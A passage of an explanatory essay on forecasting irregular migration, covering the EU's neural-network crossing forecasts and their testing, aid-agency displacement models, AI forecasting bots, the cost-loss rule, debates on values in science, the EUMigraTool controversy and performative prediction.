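- class 0.5 if s ≤ x < 2s
- class 1 if x ≥ 2s

Here x is the number of crossings detected in the month, and s is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of past figures for the same calendar month. If s for July is 4,000 on some route, a July with 3,000 crossings is in class 0, one with 6,000 is in class 0.5 and one with 9,000 is in class 1.

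Experts estimate x for a future month by considering conflicts, economic conditions, smuggling and recent trends, and the modellers translate these expectations into a class. They can also choose values between the classes, such as 0.2 for a quiet route with signs of trouble, or values above 1 if they expect a record number of crossings.

The computer then trains many networks, each starting from different random settings, and keeps the best 100. For each month of the coming year, it discards the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of their results. It then creates 10,000 artificial years by picking one of the remaining values at random for each month, and adds up each year's crossings. The published forecast is the range from the smallest of these totals to the largest.

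This range mainly reflects how much the networks' forecasts differ once someone has chosen the class, rather than the full uncertainty. If the experts expect a calm year and a war breaks out, those forecasts may be close together but wrong. Picking each month separately also lets high months offset low ones, whereas a real surge tends to last. The range has no stated probability, so nobody can check its calibration.

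### How well the one-year model did in its test

Bosco and colleagues tested the model on the period from February 2021 to August 2024. They forecast every 12-month stretch within it, 32 in all, each time training the networks only on earlier months. They counted how often the true total fell within the forecast range. Their main test used averaged classes, and they repeated it with rounded classes and with exact ones.

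| Route | Averaged classes | Rounded classes | Exact monthly classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| Western African | 20 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Western Balkan | 19 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 18 of 32 |

In the main test, the average error was between 0.5% and 4%, depending on the route. Bosco and colleagues call the method "very robust". An error of 4% would be remarkably low for a forecast of irregular migration a year ahead, but the design of the test explains much of the low error.

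The main problem is that the team calculated the classes from the crossings that actually took place in the forecast period, while a real forecaster has to guess them in advance. The team then averaged the classes over each half-year, to imitate analysts who have only a rough idea of what is coming. If the true classes for January to June were 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, the model received 0.5 for all six months. The scores therefore apply only if analysts correctly foresee the general level of migration, which is the hardest part of the task. The rounded classes in the table come from the same future figures, so they have the same problem, but they do show how sensitive the results can be. Rounding the half-yearly averages to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1 cut the Western Balkan result from 19 of 32 to 10 and raised the average error there from about 4,900 crossings to 11,100.

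The team also measured error leniently, as the distance from the true total to the nearest edge of the forecast range. If the forecast is 10,000 to 20,000 crossings and 21,000 occur, the error is 1,000, although the middle of the range is off by 6,000. Any total inside the range counts as zero error, so a wide range scores better than a narrow one. The paper's error tables don't include the widths of the ranges.

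The 32 test periods also overlap too much to count as separate tests. Each one shares 11 of its 12 months with the next, and together they cover only three years and seven months, so one unusual year can affect a dozen or more results in a row. The paper does not compare its forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that next year's total will equal last year's, so readers cannot tell how much skill the small errors represent. The team also trained each network on data up to the month before the forecast began, but in practice the latest two or three months would be missing.

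On the Western Balkan route, the true total fell outside the range in 14 of 32 periods even when each month's class was known perfectly. One likely reason is that the classes there are very coarse. The 2015 crisis made past figures so uneven that the standard deviation for October is almost three times the October average. October crossings could therefore be double the average and still fall in class 0. Crossings on the route more than doubled in 2021, rose another 136% in 2022 and then fell in 2023, possibly because of tighter border controls.

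From 2020, crossings on the Western African route reached up to 100 times their previous level, and the model's forecasts for the later periods were too low. Weather models trained without strong storms have a similar problem. When the modellers corrected for this by hand, allowing classes of up to 1.2, the result improved from 20 to 26 of 32. But they chose 1.2 when they already knew that crossings had soared. In a real forecast, someone would have to propose an unprecedented number before crossings reached it, and defend it to the governments that would plan for it.

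The test does support the narrower conclusion that the networks can turn a correct judgment of the general level into a plausible yearly total on the Mediterranean routes. It doesn't establish whether analysts can judge that level correctly, but the JRC could check. By November 2025 it had used the method for two years, so it should have a record of the classes that experts chose in advance. Publishing those classes with the resulting ranges and the actual totals would provide a much stronger test than the one in the paper.

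### Forecasts for aid organisations

Aid organisations need to know about displacement closer to its source, because most people who flee never reach Europe. In 2017 UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, began an experiment called Project Jetson to forecast arrivals of displaced people in the regions of Somalia at least a month ahead. Its team used data on violence and rainfall, as well as local goat prices, because families preparing to leave sold animals that would not survive the journey. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, developed with IBM, forecasts the total number of people displaced from a country, inside it or abroad, one to three years ahead.

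A forecast of such a total can have a small percentage error and still miss most of the new displacement, because most of the people counted were already displaced when the forecast was made. For example, a country might have 5 million displaced people and a forecast of 5.1 million for the next year. If 500,000 more people flee, the total reaches 5.5 million. The forecast is then only 7% too low, but it has missed four-fifths of the new displacement, which is what an aid organisation needs to prepare for. Forecasting new arrivals to within 7% would be much harder.

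These forecasts depend on staff who register displaced people, and fewer staff now do this work. UNHCR's funding fell by 25% in 2025. According to EUAA, UNHCR closed, merged or cut back 185 of its 550 offices, and more than 5,200 staff lost their jobs. At the end of June 2026, UNHCR had 17% of the money it needed for its operations in Iran, 21% in Lebanon and 28% in Afghanistan. EUAA has not yet found a measurable effect on asylum applications in Europe, but it sees a risk that people will move on if they lose help where they are. It points to Sudanese nationals, whose applications in the EU have more than doubled in a year. The cuts could increase onward migration while weakening the data that would give early warning of it.

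### Estimating past migration

For most of the world, researchers don't know how many people moved last year. For about 85% of the possible pairs of origin and destination countries, neither country reported any figures between 1990 and 2020. When both countries report, their figures can differ greatly. In 2005 Germany registered 160,000 arrivals from Poland, while Poland recorded 12,300 departures to Germany. People have to register when they move to Germany, but few people anywhere deregister when they leave.

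To fill these gaps, Gaskin and Abel (2026), in *Deep learning four decades of human migration*, used neural networks to estimate yearly migration between 230 countries and territories from 1990 to 2023. They gave the networks data on each country's economy, population, culture and politics, and trained them until their results fitted the available records, which included counts of foreign-born residents, European migration statistics and estimates from the locations of Facebook users. They estimate that the number of people moving between countries each year rose from 13 million in 2000 to about 35 million in 2023.

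The researchers tested the networks by withholding the records for a fifth of the country pairs at a time and estimating them from the rest. The correlation between estimates and records was 0.73 for the withheld pairs, compared with 0.94 for pairs used in training. The median error for the withheld pairs was 67%. Many flows are tiny, which inflates this percentage, since an estimate of ten people where five moved counts as an error of 100%. The estimates were more accurate than those from older methods based on counts of foreign-born residents. They are good enough to show which flows are large and which are growing, but hardly precise enough for a ministry to plan reception places.

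This work, which *Nature* published in 2026, estimates past migration and is not a forecasting system. Using the same networks to forecast migration in 2028 would first require forecasts of each country's economy, death rates and conflicts for that year. The networks responded most to slow-moving factors such as life expectancy, and least to data on conflicts and refugees. Gaskin and Abel think this is because wars affect only a few country pairs at a time. Those pairs are often the ones for which governments most want a forecast. The reconstruction is mainly useful to forecasters as training data, because it covers more countries and years than the data they had before.

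### General-purpose AI forecasters

The systems described so far were each built for one task, but general-purpose AI models can read the news and estimate the probability of almost any future event. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares such "bots" with people. In spring 2026, Metaculus (2026) had 173 bots answer 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. For the summer round, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small in spring, but 20 points a year before that. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional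 forecasting records.

This matters for migration because the JRC's model depends heavily on expert judgment. A bot could estimate the chance that crossings on the Central Mediterranean route will exceed 50,000 next year, and the modellers could use that estimate when they choose the class. Bots are also cheap enough that officials could ask them about every route and nationality each week. Within a year or two, officials would have hundreds of probabilities to score against events, which the JRC's yearly ranges cannot provide.

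The contests do not show how accurate those answers would be. Typical questions in the spring round were about Tesla's car deliveries and the date of a stock market filing by OpenAI, and all of them had answers within five months. Forecasting irregular migration over a whole year involves worse data and a longer wait for the answer. Bots that tie with professionals are also only about as accurate as they are, and professionals have often failed to foresee wars and sudden movements of refugees. As with weather models, bots may do well on average over ordinary questions but poorly on the rare events that matter most.

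### Wars and policy changes

In early 2026, EUAA analysts wrote that even partial destabilisation of Iran, a country of about 90 million people, could cause refugee movements of "unprecedented magnitude", though they called the idea highly speculative. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran before the agency published the report. When reporters asked for a new assessment, the agency replied that any prediction would be "irresponsible". By the middle of the year, hundreds of thousands of people in the region had left their homes, but the war had not increased asylum applications in Europe, which were 17% lower from January to June than a year earlier.

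The agency was right to be cautious, because such a forecast requires guessing whether a war will start, how many people will flee, whether they will leave the country, and whether they will then travel on to Europe. Each guess depends on the one before, and past wars are an unreliable guide. Most people who left their homes in Iran soon returned. People made about 656,000 crossings from Lebanon into Syria by 10 August, 98% of them by Syrians, many of whom had earlier fled from Syria to Lebanon. The Boko Haram insurgency displaced about 2.4 million people within Nigeria, while Gaskin and Abel estimate that only about 250,000 moved to Chad, Niger and Cameroon between 2009 and 2019.

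Governments can change migration flows just as abruptly. In March 2016 the EU and Turkey agreed to stop irregular crossings to Greece. Detections on the Eastern Mediterranean route had averaged about 85,000 a month over the previous year, and fell to 4,324 in April. Nobody could have predicted the deal from data on conflict or internet searches in Syria. Carammia and colleagues found that their model's largest errors for Syrians in Germany came mostly early in the test, while the model was still adjusting to the agreement's effects.

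It is often hard to tell which event caused a change in migration, even afterwards. Asylum applications by Venezuelans, most of whom apply in Spain, fell from about 8,300 in October 2025 to 2,400 in June 2026. In January, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Spain also offered legal status to migrants who had arrived before 2026, and about 1.17 million people applied. The EUAA thinks the Spanish scheme may have contributed to the fall, but a forecaster has at least two possible explanations for the same drop. A model trained on those months may well misjudge how much each kind of event affects future applications.

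More computing power cannot remove this limit, because the missing information does not exist yet when the forecaster starts work. Ministers may not have decided what they will do, and they may close a border in response to a forecast of high arrivals. Bosco and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' judgments mostly concern past and present developments, so unpredictable events may not enter the forecast at all. Forecasters can state which policies they have assumed, give wider ranges for longer lead times, and revise their figures when events make them outdated. But they will learn about their mistakes slowly, because a yearly forecast for five routes produces only five results a year.

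## Why a forecast does not settle what to do

Suppose a forecaster with a perfect record gives a town a 30% chance of a flood. Whether the mayor should evacuate the riverside still depends on how bad it would be to move people if no flood came, and how much worse it would be to leave them at home if one did. The cost-loss rule is a standard way for meteorologists to combine these judgments with a probability.

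### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of protection, which the town pays whether or not a flood comes. Let L be the loss that protection would prevent if one did come, and p the probability of a flood. If the town evacuates, it pays C. If it does not, it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Evacuating is the cheaper option on average when C < pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

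act when p > C/L

L includes only the losses that acting would prevent. Evacuation saves people and cars but not houses, so the value of the houses should not affect the decision to evacuate. If C, the cost of acting, is larger than L, acting is not worthwhile no matter how likely the disaster is.

Suppose an evacuation costs €200,000 in buses, shelters and lost trade, and would prevent €1 million in losses if a flood came. Evacuating is then justified when the chance of a flood is above 20%. At 30%, staying would cost €300,000 on average, which is more than the evacuation.

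But that €1 million has to include a price for danger to life, and reasonable people set that price differently. Two councillors could agree on the forecast and every other fact, and differ only on how much public money the town should spend to prevent one death.

| | First councillor | Second councillor |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable damage to property | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Chance that a flood kills one person if nobody evacuates | 10% | 10% |
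| Spending justified to prevent one death | €9 million | €3 million |
| L | €1 million | €400,000 |
| Threshold (C/L) | 20% | 50% |

At 30%, the first councillor should vote to evacuate and the second should vote against, though neither has misread the forecast. A sharper forecast might lead them to vote the same way by moving the probability below 20% or above 50%, but they would still disagree about the value of a life.

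The outcome does not settle who was right either. If no flood comes, the second councillor has saved the town €200,000, but floods follow three in ten such warnings.

The rule can be applied to harms other than financial ones if the harm from acting and the harm from not acting are of the same kind. If moving a hospital's patients would cause one death on average, and ten would die if they stayed and the hospital flooded, the threshold is a 10% chance of flooding. A doctor might still think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and want a higher threshold. The rule minimises average losses over many decisions, so a town that a single flood could bankrupt may reasonably act at a lower probability.

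### Reserving beds for asylum seekers

In *Dealing with uncertainty in international migration predictions*, Bijak (2010) proposed a similar analysis for migration forecasts, which weighs the costs of predicting too many people against those of predicting too few. For example, a ministry might be able to reserve hostel places at €15 per place per night, whether or not anyone uses them. If it runs out, it has to rent hotel rooms at €50 per person per night. C is €15 and L is €50, so a place is worth reserving if the chance that someone will need it is above 15/50, or 30%.

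Each additional place is less likely to be needed than the one before. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance that more than 4,000 people will need a place, a 30% chance of more than 5,000 and a 21% chance of more than 5,600. The ministry should reserve 5,000 places. Reserving only 4,000, the middle of the forecast, would leave a 50% chance of running out.

The €50 counts only the ministry's money. When hostels and hotels are full, some people sleep in tents or on the street. An official who would spend another €20 a night to prevent that has an L of €70, a threshold of 21% and a target of 5,600 places. Another official with the same forecast might keep L at €50 but add €10 to C, because the places are in a sports hall that the town would like to use. That raises the threshold to 50% and lowers the target to 4,000 places.

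This calculation needs probabilities, and Sweden's forecast of 4,200 asylum seekers for 2026 has none, so a ministry cannot use it to work out how much spare capacity is worth paying for. The law may also rule out some options. Where asylum seekers have a right to shelter, officials cannot leave people without it to save money, so the calculation can only help them choose how to provide it.

### Choosing what to predict

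People make value judgments before they set a threshold, when they choose what to forecast. The European Commission's *Feasibility study on a forecasting and early warning tool for migration* (2021), written by the consultancy Ecorys, compares a broad target with a narrow one. A forecast of whether irregular arrivals in the whole EU will rise or fall over six months would mainly help politicians decide how much attention to give to borders and neighbouring countries. A forecast of how many people will cross into Greece next month without a required visa would help with operations there but would be of little use in Spain.

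Both of these targets concern border crossings. A government could instead ask how many people will need protection. An asylum seeker who arrives on a valid visa adds to that number but not to the count of crossings. If a patrol stops refugees before they reach the border, crossings fall, but just as many people need protection. A government that plans and judges its policy by crossings will therefore see this as an improvement, while a refugee organisation will not.

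Even a count of people in need depends on politics. *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023), which describes the Danish Refugee Council's displacement model, Foresight, points out that countries define a displaced person differently and that national governments approve the figures, sometimes after opaque adjustments. A model trained on those figures therefore forecasts the displacement that governments recognise.

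Different errors in the same forecast can also harm different people. The OECD's *What is the question to which forecasting is expected to respond* lists housing and health budgets, border staffing and "possible counter measures" among the uses of migration forecasts. A forecast that is too low is usually worse for a housing ministry, while one that is too high may be worse for people on their way if the government responds by closing the border. In Privacy International's *Joint statement* on the EU's AI law, campaigners warn that wrong forecasts can leave countries unprepared and can also affect people's chances of reaching an asylum procedure.

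### Choosing which errors to penalise

During training, a computer adjusts a model to minimise a loss function, a formula that scores its errors. The designers choose the formula, and they can build the ministry's priorities into it. In the hostel example, each unused place wastes €15. Each missing place costs €35, which is the €50 for a hotel room less the €15 saved on the reservation. If q is the predicted number of places and y is the number needed, the loss is:

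- 15 × (q − y) if the prediction is too high
- 35 × (y − q) if it is too low

A neural network trained on this formula should give the number that demand has a 30% chance of exceeding, here 5,000. Adding one more place would then have a 70% chance of wasting €15 and a 30% chance of saving €35, so the expected waste and the expected saving are both €10.50. If the formula penalized both errors equally, the same network trained on the same data would give 4,000. An official who sees only "5,000" cannot tell that it includes a safety margin, and may add another.

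Designers can also build in a preference without meaning to. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020), a summary of Foresight's purpose and limits, explains why Foresight's developers measured errors as percentages. Squared errors gave too much weight to outliers, and errors counted in people were hard to compare between large and small crises. These reasons are sensible, but on a percentage measure a 10% error is equally bad for a country with 100,000 displaced people and one with 5 million, even though the forecast is off by 10,000 people in the first and 500,000 in the second.

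Percentage errors also favour low forecasts. Suppose a crisis will displace either 100,000 or 300,000 people, with even chances:

| Forecast | Error if 100,000 | Error if 300,000 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 200,000 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 300,000 | 200% | 0% | 100% |

The lowest forecast gets the best score, but half the time an aid organisation that relied on it would have supplies for only a third of the people who need them. Nair and colleagues report that Foresight tends to underestimate displacement. Sudden wars may explain much of that, but selecting models by percentage error also pushes forecasts down.

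European researchers built EUMigraTool to forecast asylum applications for charities. *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, 2024) evaluates the system by its median percentage error, to limit the influence of outliers. In one test, which simulated 19 monthly forecasts, the nine largest errors could have been even larger without changing the median. But a month with an unusually large error may be the one that matters most to a charity that has run out of beds.

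### Do forecasters have to make value judgments?

Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments even in the core of their work:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one may be wrong.
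3. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgment.

For example, Rudner thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The fourth premise resembles the cost-loss rule, but uses the strength of the evidence instead of the probability.

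In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey denied that scientists' job is to accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. A doctor and a vet may both want to know whether a batch of vaccine is safe, but the doctor needs to be surer. No single standard for accepting the hypothesis suits both, but both can use a probability. Jeffrey's position supports the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should not influence how scientists weigh evidence. Its defenders generally accept that values may influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers.

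Weather services already work much as Jeffrey recommended. A forecaster who announces a 30% probability and stops there leaves the two councillors to settle their own disagreement. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that announcing 30% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. But this objection is not decisive, because a forecaster can report a degree of confidence without treating it as a proven fact.

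Heather Douglas made a stronger argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by examining what scientists do before they reach a probability. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone has to classify the doubtful slides before anyone can calculate a risk. Counting too many tumours could lead to needless regulation, and counting too few could leave people exposed to a poison. The final probability depends on such choices, which its users rarely see.

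Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal against this argument in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge their findings until what they report is beyond reasonable doubt. They could publish the cancer risk under each way of classifying the slides, or give a range that covers all the results.

A neural network that forecasts border crossings is a good test of both positions. Its designers chose crossings as the target, which reflects a view of what matters. Jeffrey's defenders can accept that, because choosing a target means choosing which question to ask. They need only insist that nobody present a forecast of detected crossings as a forecast of people needing protection.

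The loss function is a harder case. If the designers use the penalties of 15 and 35, the network's output already reflects a decision about which error is worse. Jeffrey's defenders would tell the designers to forecast the probability of every possible outcome instead. The designers could do this by training the network on the continuous ranked probability score, as Google DeepMind did for its hurricane model. This score weights every threshold equally, so a ministry and a charity can each apply their own cost-loss ratio to the same forecast. Jeffrey's approach works here, and designers have no good reason to hide a safety margin inside a single number.

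The designers still have choices to make. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, any score that rewards honest probabilities would lead to the same forecast. But with only 188 monthly figures per route, the network cannot get everything right, and the choice of score affects which errors it reduces first. Measuring errors in people gives most weight to the busiest routes, while measuring them in percentages gives more weight to quiet ones. The designers also have to decide whether to include the 2015 crisis in the training data. Leaving it out may make forecasts of ordinary months more accurate and forecasts of surges less accurate. They could follow Betz and publish a forecast for each combination of choices. But a range covering all of these forecasts might run from 20,000 to 400,000 crossings, which no ministry could plan with, so someone has to decide which possibilities to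 leave out.

Jeffrey is therefore right about the action threshold, and Douglas is right about much of the design. How much the design choices matter depends on how often forecasters can check their forecasts against what happened, and they can do this far more often for hurricanes than for yearly migration totals.

The EU's asylum agency faced Rudner's problem in late 2022, when, according to Angenendt and colleagues, it considered its four-week forecasts too unreliable to share with the Commission or the member states. Jeffrey might have advised the agency to share them with wide margins of error. By withholding them, the agency in effect judged that a poor forecast would do more harm than no forecast.

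### The dispute over EUMigraTool

The argument about inductive risk concerns the harm that wrong forecasts can do. Critics of EUMigraTool feared what governments might do with correct ones.

ITFLOWS, a consortium of research institutes, charities and a company, built the tool between 2020 and 2023 with about €5 million in EU funding. The tool uses topics in the news and past asylum applications to forecast how many people of a given nationality will apply for asylum in a given EU country the following month. Seventeen non-governmental organisations (NGOs) helped design and test it. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos give the example of a forecast that 100 to 150 people will arrive in Italy from Mali, 60% of them women, which charities could use to prepare accommodation and suitable supplies. Some of the NGOs said a month was too little time to find more beds, but others said they could still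 arrange interpreters and legal advice.

Some of the earliest warnings came from within the project. In July 2022, the French non-profit newsroom Disclose published an investigation, *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence*, that quoted draft reports by the project's ethics advisers. The advisers feared that governments might use the data to "create ghettos of migrants" or to punish people for irregular entry. The consortium replied that the drafts had not been approved. A month later, in *GEN-Requirement No.6* (Mitrou, Fee and Poblet, 2022), the project's independent ethics board asked the developers to explain how they would reduce the risk of misuse. The board added that someone with no bad intentions could also do serious harm by trusting a wrong output.

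In September 2022, civil society groups and academics called for the tool's withdrawal in Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*. They accepted that the developers meant well and had designed the tool only for NGOs and municipalities that receive asylum seekers. But they argued that a forecast of arrivals is as useful to a border force as to a charity, and that the consortium could not keep it from governments. Authorities could use it to prepare pushbacks, in which guards force people back across a border without letting them apply for asylum. The signatories also argued that a lack of information is not why Europe treats migrants badly. The events of 2015 partly support this, since governments had plenty of warning and did not prepare.

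They had reason to doubt that only humanitarian groups would use the tool. According to Disclose, the EU's border agency, Frontex, supplied data to the project and in 2021 named it among the EU research projects with the most operational potential. TNI (2026), a research institute critical of EU border policy, reports that the project's coordinator presented it at a Frontex workshop that year. Angenendt and colleagues found that both Frontex and the Commission were interested in wider uses, while the developers were under pressure to find more funding.

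The developers answered that the tool was meant only to help with reception. They gave access only to registered users, and the forecasts contained no personal data. The coordinator, Cristina Blasi Casagran, told Disclose that the software would not be "misused" and would help allocate resources better. In a public reply that TNI quotes, the consortium conceded that misuse could have consequences it had not foreseen, but said its legal and ethics teams were monitoring the risk.

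A better argument for the developers than these assurances is that withdrawing EUMigraTool would have taken forecasts away from charities but not from border guards. Frontex already had about 70 staff working on risk analysis and was developing its own model to forecast movements about three months ahead, and EUMigraTool relied on Eurostat statistics and news data that anyone can obtain. If charities have no warning, people arrive in places where nobody has prepared for them.

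The cost-loss rule helps show where the developers and the signatories disagree. Withdrawal is the protective measure, and C is the help that asylum seekers would lose. L is the harm to people whom guards would turn back, and p is the probability that guards would turn them back only because of this tool. The developers can argue that p is tiny because Frontex has its own forecasts. The signatories can reply that even a small p is too much because L includes deaths and the loss of the right to asylum. Some of them would reject the calculation altogether, because they do not think anyone may sacrifice one person's right to asylum to give someone else a bed.

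Whether to withdraw a forecasting tool also depends on what it predicts. A forecast of the monthly total of asylum applications in Italy does not show where to station patrol boats, but a government could still use it to justify closing a crossing or sending more guards. The case for withdrawal would be much stronger if the tool forecast the place and day of crossings.

The developers largely kept to their limit. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos write that policymakers have no access to the tool, and that the consortium would not merge it with government-owned systems. The consortium approached the Danish Refugee Council, which lacked the capacity to take the tool on, and by the end of 2024 the project was on hold. But the consortium also published reports every six months that presented the main results to policymakers. The limit also depended on the people in charge, and other owners might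 have decided differently.

### Leaving out the destination

The Danish Refugee Council originally planned for Foresight to predict where displaced people would go as well as how many there would be. It dropped the destinations, a restriction that applies regardless of who controls access to Foresight. Angenendt and colleagues link this decision to the risk of political misuse, while the Centre for Humanitarian Data cites ethics, access to data and accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether the council would have left out the destinations if it could have forecast them well.

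Alexander Kjærum, an analyst who worked on Foresight, was also on the users' board of ITFLOWS. He told Disclose there was a big risk that forecasts would reach governments that would use them "to throw up more barbed wire".

Not producing a forecast is a stronger safeguard than keeping a list of registered users, because nobody can leak, sell or demand a forecast that does not exist. The council can still use the national totals for its main purposes, planning its work each year and showing donors where needs are growing.

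However, the restriction also hurts displaced people by making aid harder to plan. An aid team in Chad needs to know how many people will arrive there, and it cannot work out where to send tents from a total for Sudan. The Centre for Humanitarian Data acknowledges that the omission limits the model's practical use. Governments can also make their own estimates of destinations, so the council may have given up useful information without keeping it from them.

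The council does make some local forecasts. A separate model forecasts displacement within 15 regions of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, three or four months ahead, to help aid organisations there. Such a forecast is less useful to European border forces because it concerns people who are still in their own countries. But local forecasts carry other dangers. Angenendt and colleagues mention deliberate attacks on aid convoys as one risk of collecting and using such data in humanitarian work.

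## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Critics of EUMigraTool feared that governments would use its forecasts to turn people back. If a government did so, fewer people would arrive than the tool had predicted, and a sound forecast would look wrong.

Suppose an agency forecasts 50,000 arrivals on a sea route next year. The government pays a neighbouring country to stop the boats, and 30,000 people arrive. Perhaps the agency was right about what would have happened without the deal, and the deal kept 20,000 people away. Or perhaps 30,000 would have come anyway, and the government wasted its money. Nobody can tell which is true from the total alone.

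An evacuation can make a forecast of a hurricane's death toll wrong, but it can't change the storm's path. If an official forecasts 200 deaths, residents leave the coast and five people die, the forecast was badly wrong but may have saved 195 lives. A forecast of migrant arrivals is more like the forecast of deaths, because governments can change the number of arrivals and often want to.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

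Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Developers normally assume that their model has no effect on the data. They look for the settings, θ, that give the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of cases, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use the model with those settings. Developers then have to minimise the "performative risk":

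PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, developers can lower this risk by fitting the model to the world better or by changing the world. In a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first learning and the second steering.

In 1928, long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be reliable because people would react to them. Some forecasts are self-defeating, as when an app shows an empty road and drivers fill it. Others are self-fulfilling, as when a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of irregular crossings could be either. A high forecast would be self-defeating if it led to a border deal that reduced crossings. But if it led to extra patrols, they might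 detect more of the people who cross, so recorded crossings could rise even if the number of people crossing did not.

A forecaster can try to allow for the reaction to the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast will still come true if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose 50,000 migrants would come if the government did nothing, and it does nothing when the forecast is 30,000 or lower. For every 1,000 above that, it takes measures that keep away 1,000 people. A forecast of 40,000 would then come true, because the measures would keep away 10,000 of the 50,000.

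| Published forecast | Arrivals | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 too low |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | None |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 too high |

Only the forecast of 40,000 comes true. Perdomo and colleagues would call it performatively stable, meaning that once it is used, no other forecast fits the resulting data better. A stable forecast need not lead to the best outcome. A minister who wants few arrivals would prefer the agency to publish 50,000, while a refugee organisation might prefer 30,000.

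A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss after people have reacted to it, so the optimum depends on what the loss measures. The optimal forecast here is again 40,000 if the loss measures forecasting error. If the loss is the number of arrivals, the optimal forecast is the highest one the government will believe, and a forecaster who published it would be making policy.

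Even forecasters who care only about accuracy can improve their scores by influencing the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a version with simple numbers, heads has a 70% chance if the forecaster announces 50%, and the chance rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the announcement. Announcing 75% makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. But announcing 83% gives a slightly better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it raises the chance of heads to about 77%, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

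Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, but this does not always help. If the agency in the table uses each year's total as its next forecast, it will publish 50,000, see 30,000 people arrive, publish 30,000, see 50,000 arrive, and keep alternating. If each extra 1,000 in the forecast kept away only 500 people, the swings would shrink and the forecast would settle at about 43,300. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model when outcomes are not too sensitive to the model.

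With an all-or-nothing response, no single forecast can come true. Suppose the government closes the route only if the forecast exceeds 35,000 arrivals. If it closes the route, 30,000 people come; if it doesn't, 50,000 do. Any forecast above 35,000 is then too high, and any other forecast is too low. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can still be right on average if they choose their forecasts partly at random. In this example, the agency would forecast slightly over 35,000 three times in four and slightly under 35,000 otherwise. Arrivals would average 35,000, but each forecast would be wrong by about 5,000 or 15,000 people. More broadly, Perdomo argues that forecasts can pass strict calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

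### What will happen, and what will happen if the bill passes

To tell legislators how many people will come next year, a forecaster needs patterns that will continue to hold. The similar question of how many will come if they pass a particular bill requires evidence of how that bill would affect migration.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with two officials. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs to know only how likely rain is, but the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain. In their notation, slightly simplified, the value of changing a decision has two parts:

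dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

Here X is the decision, Y is the outcome (rain) and π is the payoff. The first part is the direct benefit of the decision, which depends on how much rain falls, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second part is the decision's effect on the rain, multiplied by the value of that change. This second part is zero for an umbrella, which does not affect the weather. For a rain dance the first part is zero, because dancing has no benefit unless it changes the weather.

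Reserving hostel beds is close to an umbrella problem, because it prepares for arrivals with little effect on how many people come. Paying a neighbouring country to stop boats is a rain-dance problem, since the aim is to reduce arrivals. Many bills combine the two. For example, a cut in benefits for asylum seekers saves money on each person who comes, and its supporters may also expect fewer people to come.

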